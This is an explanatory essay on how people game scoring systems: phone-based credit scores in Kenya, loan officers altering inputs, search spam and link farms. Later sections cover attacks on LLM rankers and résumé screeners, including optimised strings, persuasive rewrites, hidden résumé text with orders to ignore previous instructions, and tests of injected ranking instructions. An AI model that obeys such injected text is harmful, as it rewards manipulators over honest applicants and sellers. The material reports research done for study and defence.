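An extra cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5, so texts were 49 times as responsive. Both estimates are rough, and the standard error for texts is 16, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

The researchers then fitted the same cost function as in the effort model above, where people shift a signal by its weight divided by its difficulty. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives the difficulty of more than 60 signals, including these:

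| Signal | Difficulty (cents per unit squared) | Extra units a week at one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People called in working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Variability of texts sent between weekdays | 28.15 | 0.04 |

Calls received are harder to fake than calls made, because someone else has to make them. Texts received are almost as easy to fake as texts sent, perhaps because a text usually gets a reply. Variability is about 800 times harder to change than a simple count, though the comparison is loose because the two are measured in different units. How well a signal predicted did not indicate how hard it was to fake. For example, the phone's average battery level was among the best predictors in the data, and people could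 easily change it.

Some of the difficulty estimates are enormous. The one for adding a second to one's average call is over three million, which probably means only that participants didn't respond to the offer. The estimation method also pushes uncertain estimates towards no response. When the researchers asked outsiders to guess how people would react, one pointed out that two friends could leave a line open all day. The estimates describe what participants did within a week for the payments offered, and a signal could become much easier to fake once a trick like this spread.

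Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could shift signals about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. The easier a signal was to shift on average, the more its ease varied from person to person, almost in proportion. Hard signals tended to be hard for everybody, rather than easy for a handful, so average difficulty was a fairly good guide.

### Two rules with three signals each

For each target, Björkegren and colleagues trained two rules. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak signals, and took people's normal behaviour as fixed. The manipulation-aware rule chose its constant $\alpha$ and weights $\beta$ to minimise

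$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta'\left(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, $x_i$ is their normal behaviour and $C_i$ holds their faking difficulties. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is how far they will shift their signals in response to the weights. Without it, the formula is ordinary regression.

Each rule used at most three of the more than 1,000 indicators the app recorded, partly so that participants could read it on a cheap phone. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing and weighting a few signals, rather than a narrow evaluator with a holistic one. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income.

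For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, barely changed the payment for calls, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake.

The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the scoring rule. Under an opaque rule, participants knew only the target and the maximum reward. Under a transparent rule, they saw the weights and could use sliders to calculate their earnings. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that raised earnings under the opaque rule, compared with 75% under the transparent rule.

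This table pools all the targets. Each error is the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid (the root mean squared error).

| Condition | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 | 1,391 people |
| Opaque rule | $3.78 | $3.71 | 1,344 participant-weeks, used for both rules |
| Transparent rule | $4.64 | $4.13 | 1,246 and 1,298 participant-weeks |

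The manipulation-aware rule is slightly less accurate when nobody has a reason to game the score. Under transparency, its error is 11% lower than the standard rule's. If the two rules were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The 2% advantage under opacity could easily be due to chance, as could the result for income alone, where the transparent rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48 in samples of only 90 and 74 participant-weeks.

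Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised error by 23%, while publishing a manipulation-aware rule instead raised error by 9.3%. These figures may overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers chose targets for which the two approaches gave noticeably different rules, and such targets are likely to be unusually sensitive to gaming. An early programming mistake also distorted how the deployed rules allowed for differences in gaming ability, but the researchers estimate from their model that the median deployed rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that the corrected one would have.

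The model overestimated the standard rule's error under transparency, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the manipulation-aware rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the $4.13 observed. The appendix suggests that the method works mainly by avoiding rules prone to gaming, so the cost estimates may not need to be very precise.

A test with guessed costs partly supports this. The researchers asked 171 people, including some experts, how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations for income, a rule based on the guesses still cut the error under transparency from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. For intelligence, which the researchers measured with a reasoning test, the guesses made no real difference.

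A lender could also drop every signal that people can easily fake. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this by allowing only signals that were harder than the median to fake. The error for income was $3.60, almost as good as under the manipulation-aware rule. For intelligence it was $4.99, no better than under the standard rule and slightly worse than the manipulation-aware rule's $4.98. Easily faked signals still carry information, and a rule that gives them a small weight can use some of it without giving people much reason to fake them.

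### Retraining, and the danger of one more question

Lenders more often keep the rule secret and retrain it as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with the costs they had measured, refitting the standard rule each round to the behaviour the previous version had produced. The error fell for about four rounds, nearly to that of the manipulation-aware rule, and then rose, so a lender that evaluated retraining after four rounds would have missed the deterioration. The deterioration was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up worse than if it had never been retrained.

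In Frankel and Kartik's example, refitting swung back and forth but eventually settled. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an invented example with three signals in which it never settles. The first rule has a squared error of 0.25 on normal behaviour and about 4,200 once people respond to the rule. Retraining moves weight away from the signal that is easiest to fake, and the error falls to about 1,490. That signal then looks reliable again in the new data, so the next round restores its weight and the error returns to about 4,200. The swings are still large after a thousand rounds. If each round instead retrains on all the data collected so far, rather than just the latest round, the error settles at 7.2, compared with 6.9 for the manipulation-aware rule.

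These rules are all weighted sums. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), also covers decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the effect of one signal can depend on another. It gives a theoretical example in which adding one question ruins the whole tree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 loan applicants would repay. Forty-five of them have a long savings record, which is hard to fake, and none of the other 50 applicants do. A decision tree that uses only savings records classifies 95 applicants correctly. The five good borrowers it misses all make a lot of phone calls, and none of the bad borrowers do, so a standard algorithm adds a check on calls for applicants without a long savings record. The tree then classifies everyone in the past data correctly. But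 once applicants know about the check, the 50 bad borrowers start making a lot of calls, the lender approves everyone, and the tree is right about only 50 applicants.

The tree accepts either signal, so an applicant needs to fake only the easier one, whereas the hiring rule credited a keyword only if the work history supported it. An algorithm designed to account for manipulation would leave out the question about calls.

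It wouldn't always choose the simpler tree, though. In another example from the draft, one signal doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones in past data, but only good borrowers can afford to change it. An algorithm that accounts for this can use the signal to classify everyone correctly, while a standard tree classifies only 18% correctly.

### Rent, bank balances and rented credit histories

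Lenders can also consider rent and utility payments, or data on an applicant's bank transactions. The cost of faking these signals varies widely. To show two years of punctual rent payments, a tenant normally has to pay two years' rent, and the ability to do that is close to what the lender wants to know. Faking the record would require a landlord willing to report payments that never happened. Utility bills are similar but smaller, so paying them on time proves less. If applicants can choose whether to share these records, people who paid late will tend to leave them out.

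Bank data look easier to manipulate, because an applicant can bring money into an account and then send it back. An applicant could borrow $1,000 from a cousin the day before the lender checks the balance and return it the day after. A friend could send regular "wages" and get them back in cash. A lender can make this harder by looking at a full year of balances and checking whether deposits come from a real employer. This is reasoning about likely costs, which could be tested by paying people to change one item at a time, as in Kenya.

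Some evidence suggests that people respond to balance data. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people gave the hope of larger digital loans as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. This may be improvement, since someone who saves more is better able to repay, but it is gaming if they temporarily deposit borrowed cash. The balance looks the same either way, so the lender would need to see where the money came from and how long it stayed to tell the difference.

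People can now buy one of the signals used in American credit scores, which is being an authorised user on someone else's account. An authorised user can use the account but isn't legally liable for the charges. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains how these accounts came to affect credit scores. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to consider accounts on which a person is their spouse's authorised user. But card issuers generally report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so the people who build credit scores can't tell spouses from other authorised users and effectively have to treat them alike.

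*Credit Where None Is Due?* (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013) describes a market in which consumers pay to become authorised users on strangers' established accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The account's history then counts towards their own scores and may get them credit they would not otherwise qualify for. A long record of payments is normally hard to fake because it takes years to build, but piggybacking lets someone benefit from a stranger's record for a fee.

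Scoring firms appear to have responded by looking at context. According to Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a guide from a company that sells identity-verification software, many scoring models now give less weight to authorised-user accounts, particularly if the two people don't share an address or surname. That should make a stranger's account less useful for raising a score, but it may also hurt a married daughter who has changed her name and moved away. Some card issuers deal with the problem earlier, by limiting which authorised users they report. According to LendingTree's *Credit Repair*, a consumer guide, two smaller issuers, Credit One Bank and Merrick Bank, report authorised users only if they are spouses, while several large lenders report all of them.

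Microblink also describes fraudsters who buy authorised-user status for invented people to give them a credit history without years of preparation. The firm has a commercial interest in this threat, but the mechanism is plausible. Checking surnames and addresses may not help much, since a fraudster can give an invented person a matching surname and address. Authorised-user data opened a new route for gaming, and this check probably closed it to some ordinary borrowers more effectively than to organised fraudsters.

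### When the loan officer wants the loan to pass

The bank employee who enters an applicant's data may also want the score to be high. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank used a formula to combine an external credit score with data such as age, account history, income, expenses and debts into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override its decisions.

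Loan officers could change the inputs and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, and did not fall if borrowers defaulted. One officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. It failed because its rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

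Officers ran an average of 1.83 ratings per application. They ran more when the first rating failed, and the number jumped at the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it. Officers who had made few loans in recent months ran more ratings, as did more experienced officers.

The defaults suggest that these changes were not all honest corrections. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of ratings was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after accounting for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also more common when officers ran the ratings in quick succession, and when they had lowered a customer's recorded costs or debts, which is easier to fake than extra income or assets. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl,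 2020), again reports significant manipulation even when ratings use only hard information, meaning recorded facts and figures. Excluding officers' judgement from the ratings removed one opportunity for gaming, but officers were still in charge of the data.

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks that allowed loan officers more judgement. A model combined a score from the firm's accounts and payment history with the officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as management quality and business outlook. The answers had no effect on the rating of a firm with a weak financial score, but they could change the rating substantially if the score was strong. The officer could also raise or lower the model's rating after filing a reason.

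For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer with no stake in how much the bank lent had to approve the loan officer's proposal. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed this approval, even though the check should have discouraged inflation. Credit officers, who seem to have expected this, marked the ratings down. The more experienced loan officers moved their exaggeration to the parts of the rating that were hardest to observe and that credit officers were least likely to correct.

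Brown and colleagues conclude that the second review did not make ratings more informative. But three of the banks required approval for over 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the result. The researchers also mention earlier work that found internal risk management did reduce credit risk in mortgages, where loan officers have less discretion.

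Judgement can still draw on information that the formula lacks. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers according to how much they lent. These officers made 31% more new loans, and the loans were 15% larger. They gave more weight to hard information, and the borrowers they approved looked the same on paper as before. Yet those borrowers defaulted 24% more often, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking unfavourable soft information, such as impressions of an applicant that never reach the file. Before the change, this information had apparently helped officers turn away people whose figures looked fine.

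The bank could have lost this protection even with the same signals and officers, because it was paying the officers to ignore it. Brown and colleagues cite experimental evidence that rewarding officers for loan quality makes them screen applicants more carefully and lowers credit risk. They doubt that having a colleague check each rating is a good substitute.

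## Search ranking: adding signals while publishers adapt

A bank can change what it pays its loan officers for, but a search engine doesn't pay the publishers whose pages it ranks. A high rank brings publishers visitors and sales whether or not their pages are good. Search engines can instead change the signals they use to rank pages. They have done this for about three decades, and publishers have adapted each time.

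### From repeated words to borrowed reputations

Early search engines ranked pages by the words on them. One signal was the keywords meta tag, a list of terms in a page's code that visitors don't normally see. Google (2009) explains that publishers filled the tag with irrelevant words so often that the company stopped using it. Publishers could fake this signal with almost no effort and without annoying readers.

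Repeating words in the visible text has a slightly bigger drawback for publishers, because it makes the page worse to read. A ranker can also make repetition less effective. Under BM25, a classic formula for matching words, each further occurrence of a search term adds less to the page's score than the one before. With a common setting and a page of average length, ten occurrences add just under twice as much as one, whereas a plain count would add ten times as much.

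Google added links. Its PageRank algorithm gives a page a higher score if more pages link to it, and a link counts for more when the page it comes from has a high score itself:

$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over the pages $q$ that link to page $p$, $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A link is harder to fake than a word when another publisher has to give it, much as incoming calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones in Kenya, but one publisher can own both pages. A page that nobody links to scores $0.15/N$. If its owner sets up a link farm of 100 such pages, each linking only to the first, the first page's score becomes 86 times as high.

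PageRank was never Google's only ranking signal. In *Google doesn't use the keywords meta tag in web search*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts said in 2009 that there were over two hundred. Links still affect ranking enough that people fake them. Google's spam policies prohibit buying links for ranking purposes, excessive link exchanges, automated link building and forum comments stuffed with links. Publishers may sell links as advertising if they label them so that the links pass on no ranking credit, but this relies on sellers to be honest.

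A site's reputation is a signal too. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. This is reasonable because a new page has no record of its own, but it also lets people benefit from a record that someone else built. Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school's domain and sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site. Like people who pay to become authorised users on a stranger's credit card, these publishers can easily buy the use of a record that would be hard to build.

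Google uses human reviewers to help judge whether a publisher is renting out its site's reputation. They consider whether a suspect section matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. A coupon section with a named editor and links from the home page would probably pass, while an unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace and unconnected to the rest of a business publication, probably would not. A publisher who wants to rent out space could respond by adding the house design, an editor's name and a menu link, which would be partly real editorial work and partly the appearance of it.

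In the European Economic Area, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the main domain, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages on their own merits. This removes the advantage of the publisher's reputation without requiring anyone to judge how well the section fits the site, but it could also deny that advantage to a legitimate new section.

Google also employs people to rate search results. According to Google, their ratings help it evaluate its ranking systems and don't directly influence any page's rank. A publisher who impressed one rater would therefore gain nothing immediate.

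### What students do to climb a ranking

Outsiders can't experiment on Google's ranker, so the controlled evidence comes from competitions in which students rewrite short documents to rank higher. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) used documents from a competition with 52 students, 31 queries and eight rounds. The students earned bonus marks for ranking high. They could see everyone's previous documents and their rankings, but not the ranking function.

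Goren and colleagues ranked these documents again with two functions, RankSVM and LambdaMART, that used the same 26 features. RankSVM is a weighted sum of the features, while LambdaMART is more flexible because it combines many decision trees. From one round to the next, the top document changed about 60% of the time under LambdaMART and 40% under RankSVM. RankSVM was also slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

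They also varied regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model simpler. For a weighted sum, this means smaller weights. If $w$ is the list of weights and someone changes a document's features by $v$, its score can move by at most

$$|f(d+v)-f(d)|\le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert .$$

Goren and colleagues infer from the inequality that smaller weights make rankings more stable. This doesn't quite follow, because halving every weight also halves the gaps between documents, so the ranking is just as easy to upset. Regularisation has to help by changing the weights relative to one another. In the competition data, it did go with more stable rankings, both for RankSVM and for LambdaMART, where it meant fewer and smaller trees. Goren and colleagues conjecture that, for any ranker, the less the ranking function depends on the particular data used to train it (the lower its variance),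 the more stable its rankings will be.

Frankel and Kartik advise putting less weight on manipulable data. Ordinary regularisation is similar in that it shrinks weights, but it takes no account of which signals people can manipulate. Too much regularisation can also reduce accuracy, as it did for RankSVM on a large collection of web pages when the penalty was very strong.

Stability is only a partial measure of resistance to gaming, since a ranker that ignored every edit would be perfectly stable but never reward an improvement. The students also competed under a version of LambdaMART, so their edits may have suited that ranker better than RankSVM. The comparison shows how each ranker responds to the same edits, but not what the students would have written if they had competed under RankSVM.

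Later competitions did let students adapt to different rankers. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) reports on 84 students who wrote documents of up to 150 words on 30 topics over ten rounds. Each document competed for three queries that expressed the same need in different words, and the student's bonus depended on the median of its three ranks. Two competitions used a feature-based ranker and two used a neural one. Students could use generative AI in one competition of each pair.

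At least 65% of the documents that won any of a topic's three queries won all three under the feature-based ranker, compared with fewer than 9% under the neural ranker. Documents that won only some of the queries also ranked lower on the others under the neural ranker, averaging between third and fourth place rather than between second and third.

It isn't obvious which ranker was more holistic. The neural ranker was BERT, a language model that interprets words in context, while the feature-based ranker combined nine signals, including word matches, document length and BERT's own score.

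The neural ranker was harder to beat with a single document, mainly because its rankings for the three phrasings differed more from each other. This sensitivity could be a fault as much as a defence, since people who want the same thing should arguably get similar results however they phrase the question. Publishers could also get around it by writing a separate page for each phrasing. The students couldn't try this because each had only one document per topic. Google's spam policies already prohibit a version of this tactic, called doorway abuse, where sites create many similar pages for similar searches.

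The students mostly gamed the two rankers in the same way, by copying previous winners. Of 44 AI prompts they shared, 24 included at least one winning document from the previous round. Documents became longer and used a wider range of common words under both rankers, but more noticeably under the feature-based one, which scored these features directly. The annotators found no difference in quality between the two sets of competitions, and more than 97% of all the documents were relevant to their topic. The neural ranker therefore reduced what one document could win without clearly making the documents better or worse.

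Nachimovsky and Raiber also analyse a simplified game in which $n$ publishers compete for $m$ queries. Each publisher divides a document's emphasis among the queries. A document scores best on a query when it gives that query a share $p$ of its emphasis, and any more than that lowers its score, as keyword stuffing might. A stable outcome, in which nobody can gain by rewriting alone, exists only if

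$$p\le \frac{1}{\max\left(\lceil 2m/n-1\rceil,\,1\right)},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With one query, this is always true. With two publishers and three queries, it requires $p$ to be at most 0.5. Even at exactly 0.5, the publishers can go round in circles, each rewriting to beat the other's latest version until they are back in the same position with their roles reversed. Rankings can therefore keep changing even if the search engine never alters its ranker. The formula doesn't explain the students' behaviour, because it always allows a stable outcome with five competitors and three queries, and the real rankers didn't have this kind of peak.

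Language models can now do the rewriting. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the results of simulated ranking competitions. Five models then competed over 30 rounds, so each would have won 20% of rounds by chance. The best trained model won 60% of rounds against untrained models of other kinds and 75% against untrained copies of itself. Other trained models gained less, and one did no better than its best untrained rival when competing against other kinds of models.

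Replacing the ranker gave only partial protection. Models trained against one ranker won between 27% and 58% of rounds under rankers they had not trained on. The 58% came from a model trained on a ranker that compares meanings and tested under BM25, which only matches words. Not all of these wins came from gaming. In the first round, the trained model's documents were also more relevant than its rivals', and the gap narrowed as the rivals improved.

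### A year of product reviews

Real publishers have more money at stake than students and can build whole websites. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones", from August 2022 to September 2023. For most of that time, they collected the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which relays Google's results.

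Affiliate links earn a publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. A review with such links can be honest, but its publisher may earn more by ranking higher than by testing products. In the study, pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results and over 40% of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's, compared with 2.35% of a large sample of the web. A large gap is natural because that sample covers every kind of page, but higher-ranked results also had, on average, more affiliate links, longer text, and simpler, more repetitive wording.

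Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranker during the study, including several aimed at product reviews or unhelpful content. Spam sites often disappeared after an update, sometimes within two weeks. The number of affiliate links on Google's most link-heavy pages dropped after several updates and then crept back up. Bevendorff and colleagues describe most of the effects as short-lived. Google's results still had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study, and Bing's most link-heavy pages had almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February. But the vocabulary of the pages became less varied in all three search engines, so spam may have decreased without the writing improving.

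There are also signs that gaming has moved elsewhere. Among the sites that newly entered Google's 30 most frequent, magazines were the most common type. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that adding a low-quality review section to an established publication has become a profitable business. Some spam sites used domains that had probably been bought or hijacked. Others began as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced product lists. All of these sites exploit a reputation that better pages earned. Google now tries to prevent this through its policies on expired domains and site reputation.

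ChatNoir, a research search engine included in this study, ranks pages with BM25, a simple word-matching formula. Spam sites made up 3% of the sites it returned most often, compared with 9% for Google, 23% for Bing and 31% for DuckDuckGo. On those figures, BM25 looks better than all three commercial engines, but the comparison may not be a sound basis for judging richer rankers in general.

But hardly anyone has a reason to write pages for ChatNoir. Like the accuracy of a keyword filter that no applicant has heard of, its low spam figure doesn't show how well it would work once people adapted to it. If Google switched to BM25, publishers would presumably go back to repeating words. ChatNoir also searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages, and it was worse at finding what the searches asked for. Only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% for Google and 59% for Bing,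 and Bevendorff and colleagues classed none of its most frequent sites as authentic review sites. Its spam figure may be low partly because it returned fewer reviews.

Comparing Google's results before and after an update also doesn't establish whether adding signals reduces gaming or moves it. Outsiders don't know whether an update added signals, changed the weights on old ones or removed particular sites. Spam sites often vanish regardless of updates, and generative AI was making new pages cheaper to produce in the same months. To isolate the effect of a richer ranker, researchers would need to compare it with a simpler one that faces similar publishers with the same rewards, for long enough that the publishers adapt to each. The student competitions come closer to this but have far less money at stake.

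### When a language model does the ranking

Search engines and shopping assistants increasingly use an LLM to read a few pages or product listings and choose among them. This could make rankings harder to game, because the LLM reads the whole text instead of checking a fixed list of features. But sellers write that text, so they can try to tailor it to the LLM.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing an item's description to raise its rank. It tested these edits on 729 targets, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten items, using four LLM rankers. The gain is the number of places an item climbed divided by the most it could have climbed in a list of that length. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a little under one place.

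The table gives results for the main ranker. For the last two columns, Nimase and colleagues had another LLM judge whether each description tried to influence a ranking system. At the threshold they used, this LLM wrongly flagged 6% of unedited descriptions.

| Edit | Gain in rank | Items ranked first afterwards | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after removing flagged edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
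| None | 0 | 9% | 6% | 0 |
| Strongest optimised string | 0.031 | 17% | 100% | 0 |
| Persuasive text, no feedback from the ranker | 0.053 | 15% | 15% | 0.046 |
| Persuasive text refined with the ranker's feedback | 0.179 | 32% | 60% | 0.074 |
| The same, with a different model as writer | 0.177 | 30% | 22% | 0.136 |
| Strongest rewrite of the whole description | 0.125 | 31% | 31% | 0.108 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 18% | 10% | 0.078 |

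The optimised strings are sequences that a program selects using the ranker's internal workings, and they can look like gibberish. They gained less than the stronger rewrites, even though the model that wrote the rewrites had no access to the ranker. This may be partly because the test used ranking instructions that the strings were not designed for. A seller who knew the instructions might gain more from optimised strings. Still, a seller who can't see inside a ranker seems to lose little by writing persuasive prose instead, and feedback from the ranker helps a good deal.

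For every method that gained 0.05 or more, the judge gave a randomly chosen edited description a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unedited one at least 72% of the time, and over 95% of the time for the most detectable methods. But a platform has to choose a threshold, and one high enough to avoid flagging most honest sellers also misses many of the edits. The judge caught only a tenth of the authoritative rewrites. A filter for promotional phrases caught different edits, and using both reduced the gain from the best-performing edits to 0.081 or less, but together they flagged 10% of honest descriptions.

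Using several LLM rankers might not help much. The methods that worked best on one tended to work best on the others, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. An older type of ranker, which scores each item's match to the query separately, responded differently. For example, adding quotations raised items on all four LLM rankers but lowered them on the older one. A mixed panel may therefore have fewer shared weaknesses than a panel of LLMs. But nobody asked human readers whether the quotations made the descriptions more useful, so it is unclear which kind of ranker was right.

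The sizes of these gains are uncertain. All four LLM rankers date from 2024, and the strongest rewrite gained more than three times as much on one of them as on another. In a separate check, Nimase and colleagues scored the same edited texts with two evaluation scripts and got average gains of 0.25 and 0.05. The ordering of the methods is more reliable than any single number.

A judge can also look for particular kinds of persuasion. In *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored sellers' descriptions for five persuasive devices, including false urgency, stacked endorsements and attacks on named competitors. The judge and two simpler checks together caught 90% of one type of manipulated text and 96% of another, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. They pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4% or more when every description was paraphrased or shortened.

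The judge did much worse on web passages, where it caught 50% and 77%. It also missed texts that gained rank without arguing, for example by overstating their relevance. A platform that adopted it could therefore expect sellers to rely less on arguments and more on exaggerated claims. Sellers could not rewrite their texts in response to the judge in either study, so both measure detection before sellers adapt.

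Google has extended its written rules to this kind of manipulation. Until May 2026, its definition of spam covered techniques for deceiving users or getting content ranked highly. The new wording adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, as Search Engine Land's side-by-side comparison shows. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that it introduces no new rules. The penalties are still a lower rank or removal from the results.

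On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to help website owners appear in its AI answers, which recommends valuable and unique content. Following the guide can be hard to distinguish from breaking the spam policies, because many of the policies depend on a publisher's purpose. Two sellers might add the same accurate statistic to identical descriptions, one to inform buyers and the other to rank higher. If one of the statistics were invented, Google would have more evidence of that seller's purpose, but it would have to check the claim against something the seller didn't write.

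## Hiring tools: reading the whole application

Job applicants, like online sellers, write most of the text used to rank them. A résumé usually reaches the employer as a PDF, and the screening software first extracts its text. A keyword filter only counts required words. A language-model screener prompts an LLM with the text and the job description and asks for a verdict, such as "strong match", a score out of ten or a ranking of all the applicants.

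A keyword filter rewards keywords even when nothing in the applicant's work history supports them. An LLM can discount those keywords, but it also responds to praise, instructions and style, which the filter ignores, so applicants have new ways to game it.

### Text hidden from human readers

The text that software extracts can differ from what a person sees. An applicant can type words in white on a white background, shrink them to one point or place them beyond the edge of the page. Zhang and colleagues searched for such text in résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform. Their detector checks each piece of text for tiny fonts, low contrast and a lack of visible ink. An LLM then classifies the hidden text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident.

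The detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, and manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was wrong. The researchers also examined 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. They call their estimate of about 1% a conservative lower bound. With a sample of only 100, however, the detectors could still have missed hidden text in up to 3% of résumés. Given both kinds of error, the true share could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

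In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, applicants hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience, certificates, or requirements copied from the advertisement, but no instructions to an LLM. The remaining 140 or so addressed the software directly, with text ranging from "Hire Me" to an order to ignore its previous instructions. None contained the optimised gibberish that researchers have developed to attack rankers.

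Applicants were hiding keywords in résumés before LLM screening. In the data set that goes back furthest, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés had hidden text from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the practice as increasingly common, which was true of the share in 2024 but not afterwards. On one hireEZ product, the number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied.

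Hiding keywords in a résumé may have survived as a trick because keyword filters are still in use. According to Zhang and colleagues, LLM-based systems typically sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and often begin by matching keywords. A hidden list of programming languages can go into the skills field, while "Hire Me" fits no field and may be dropped. An employer that adds an LLM after a keyword filter therefore still gives applicants a reason to fake keywords, and the same hidden words may also influence the LLM.

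Applicants may also be following old advice, since they seldom know what software an employer uses. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, so the study can't show whether hidden text helped anyone. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in tests that hidden keywords swayed small LLMs less often than other kinds of hidden text did, but hidden text swayed a version of GPT-5 set to reason very little about 91% of the time.

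General-purpose detectors of prompt injection look for instructions, so they are poorly suited to finding hidden keywords. Of 100 confirmed cases in Zhang and colleagues' data, one detector found seven and another found five. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly every honest résumé. A hidden list of skills reads like any other, so the useful clue is that a person can't see it. Checking for hidden text cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

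Employers can therefore, at little expense, make hidden text much less useful. An applicant can respond by putting the same false claims in visible type, where a recruiter may ask about them. Faking becomes riskier, but the gaming still moves from hidden text to visible text.

### When several applicants try the same trick

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when applicants compete. Two LLMs ranked pools of ten invented candidates for an IT support job. The candidates' résumés differed only in details related to quality, mainly years of experience. Some résumés also included a sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified. Others included an instruction to rate the candidate above all other applicants, whatever the résumé said.

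The table shows how many places one candidate gained by being the only one to do this. In the mixed pools, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years.

| Candidate who added text | Screener | Places gained with praise | Places gained with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equal candidates | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
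| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

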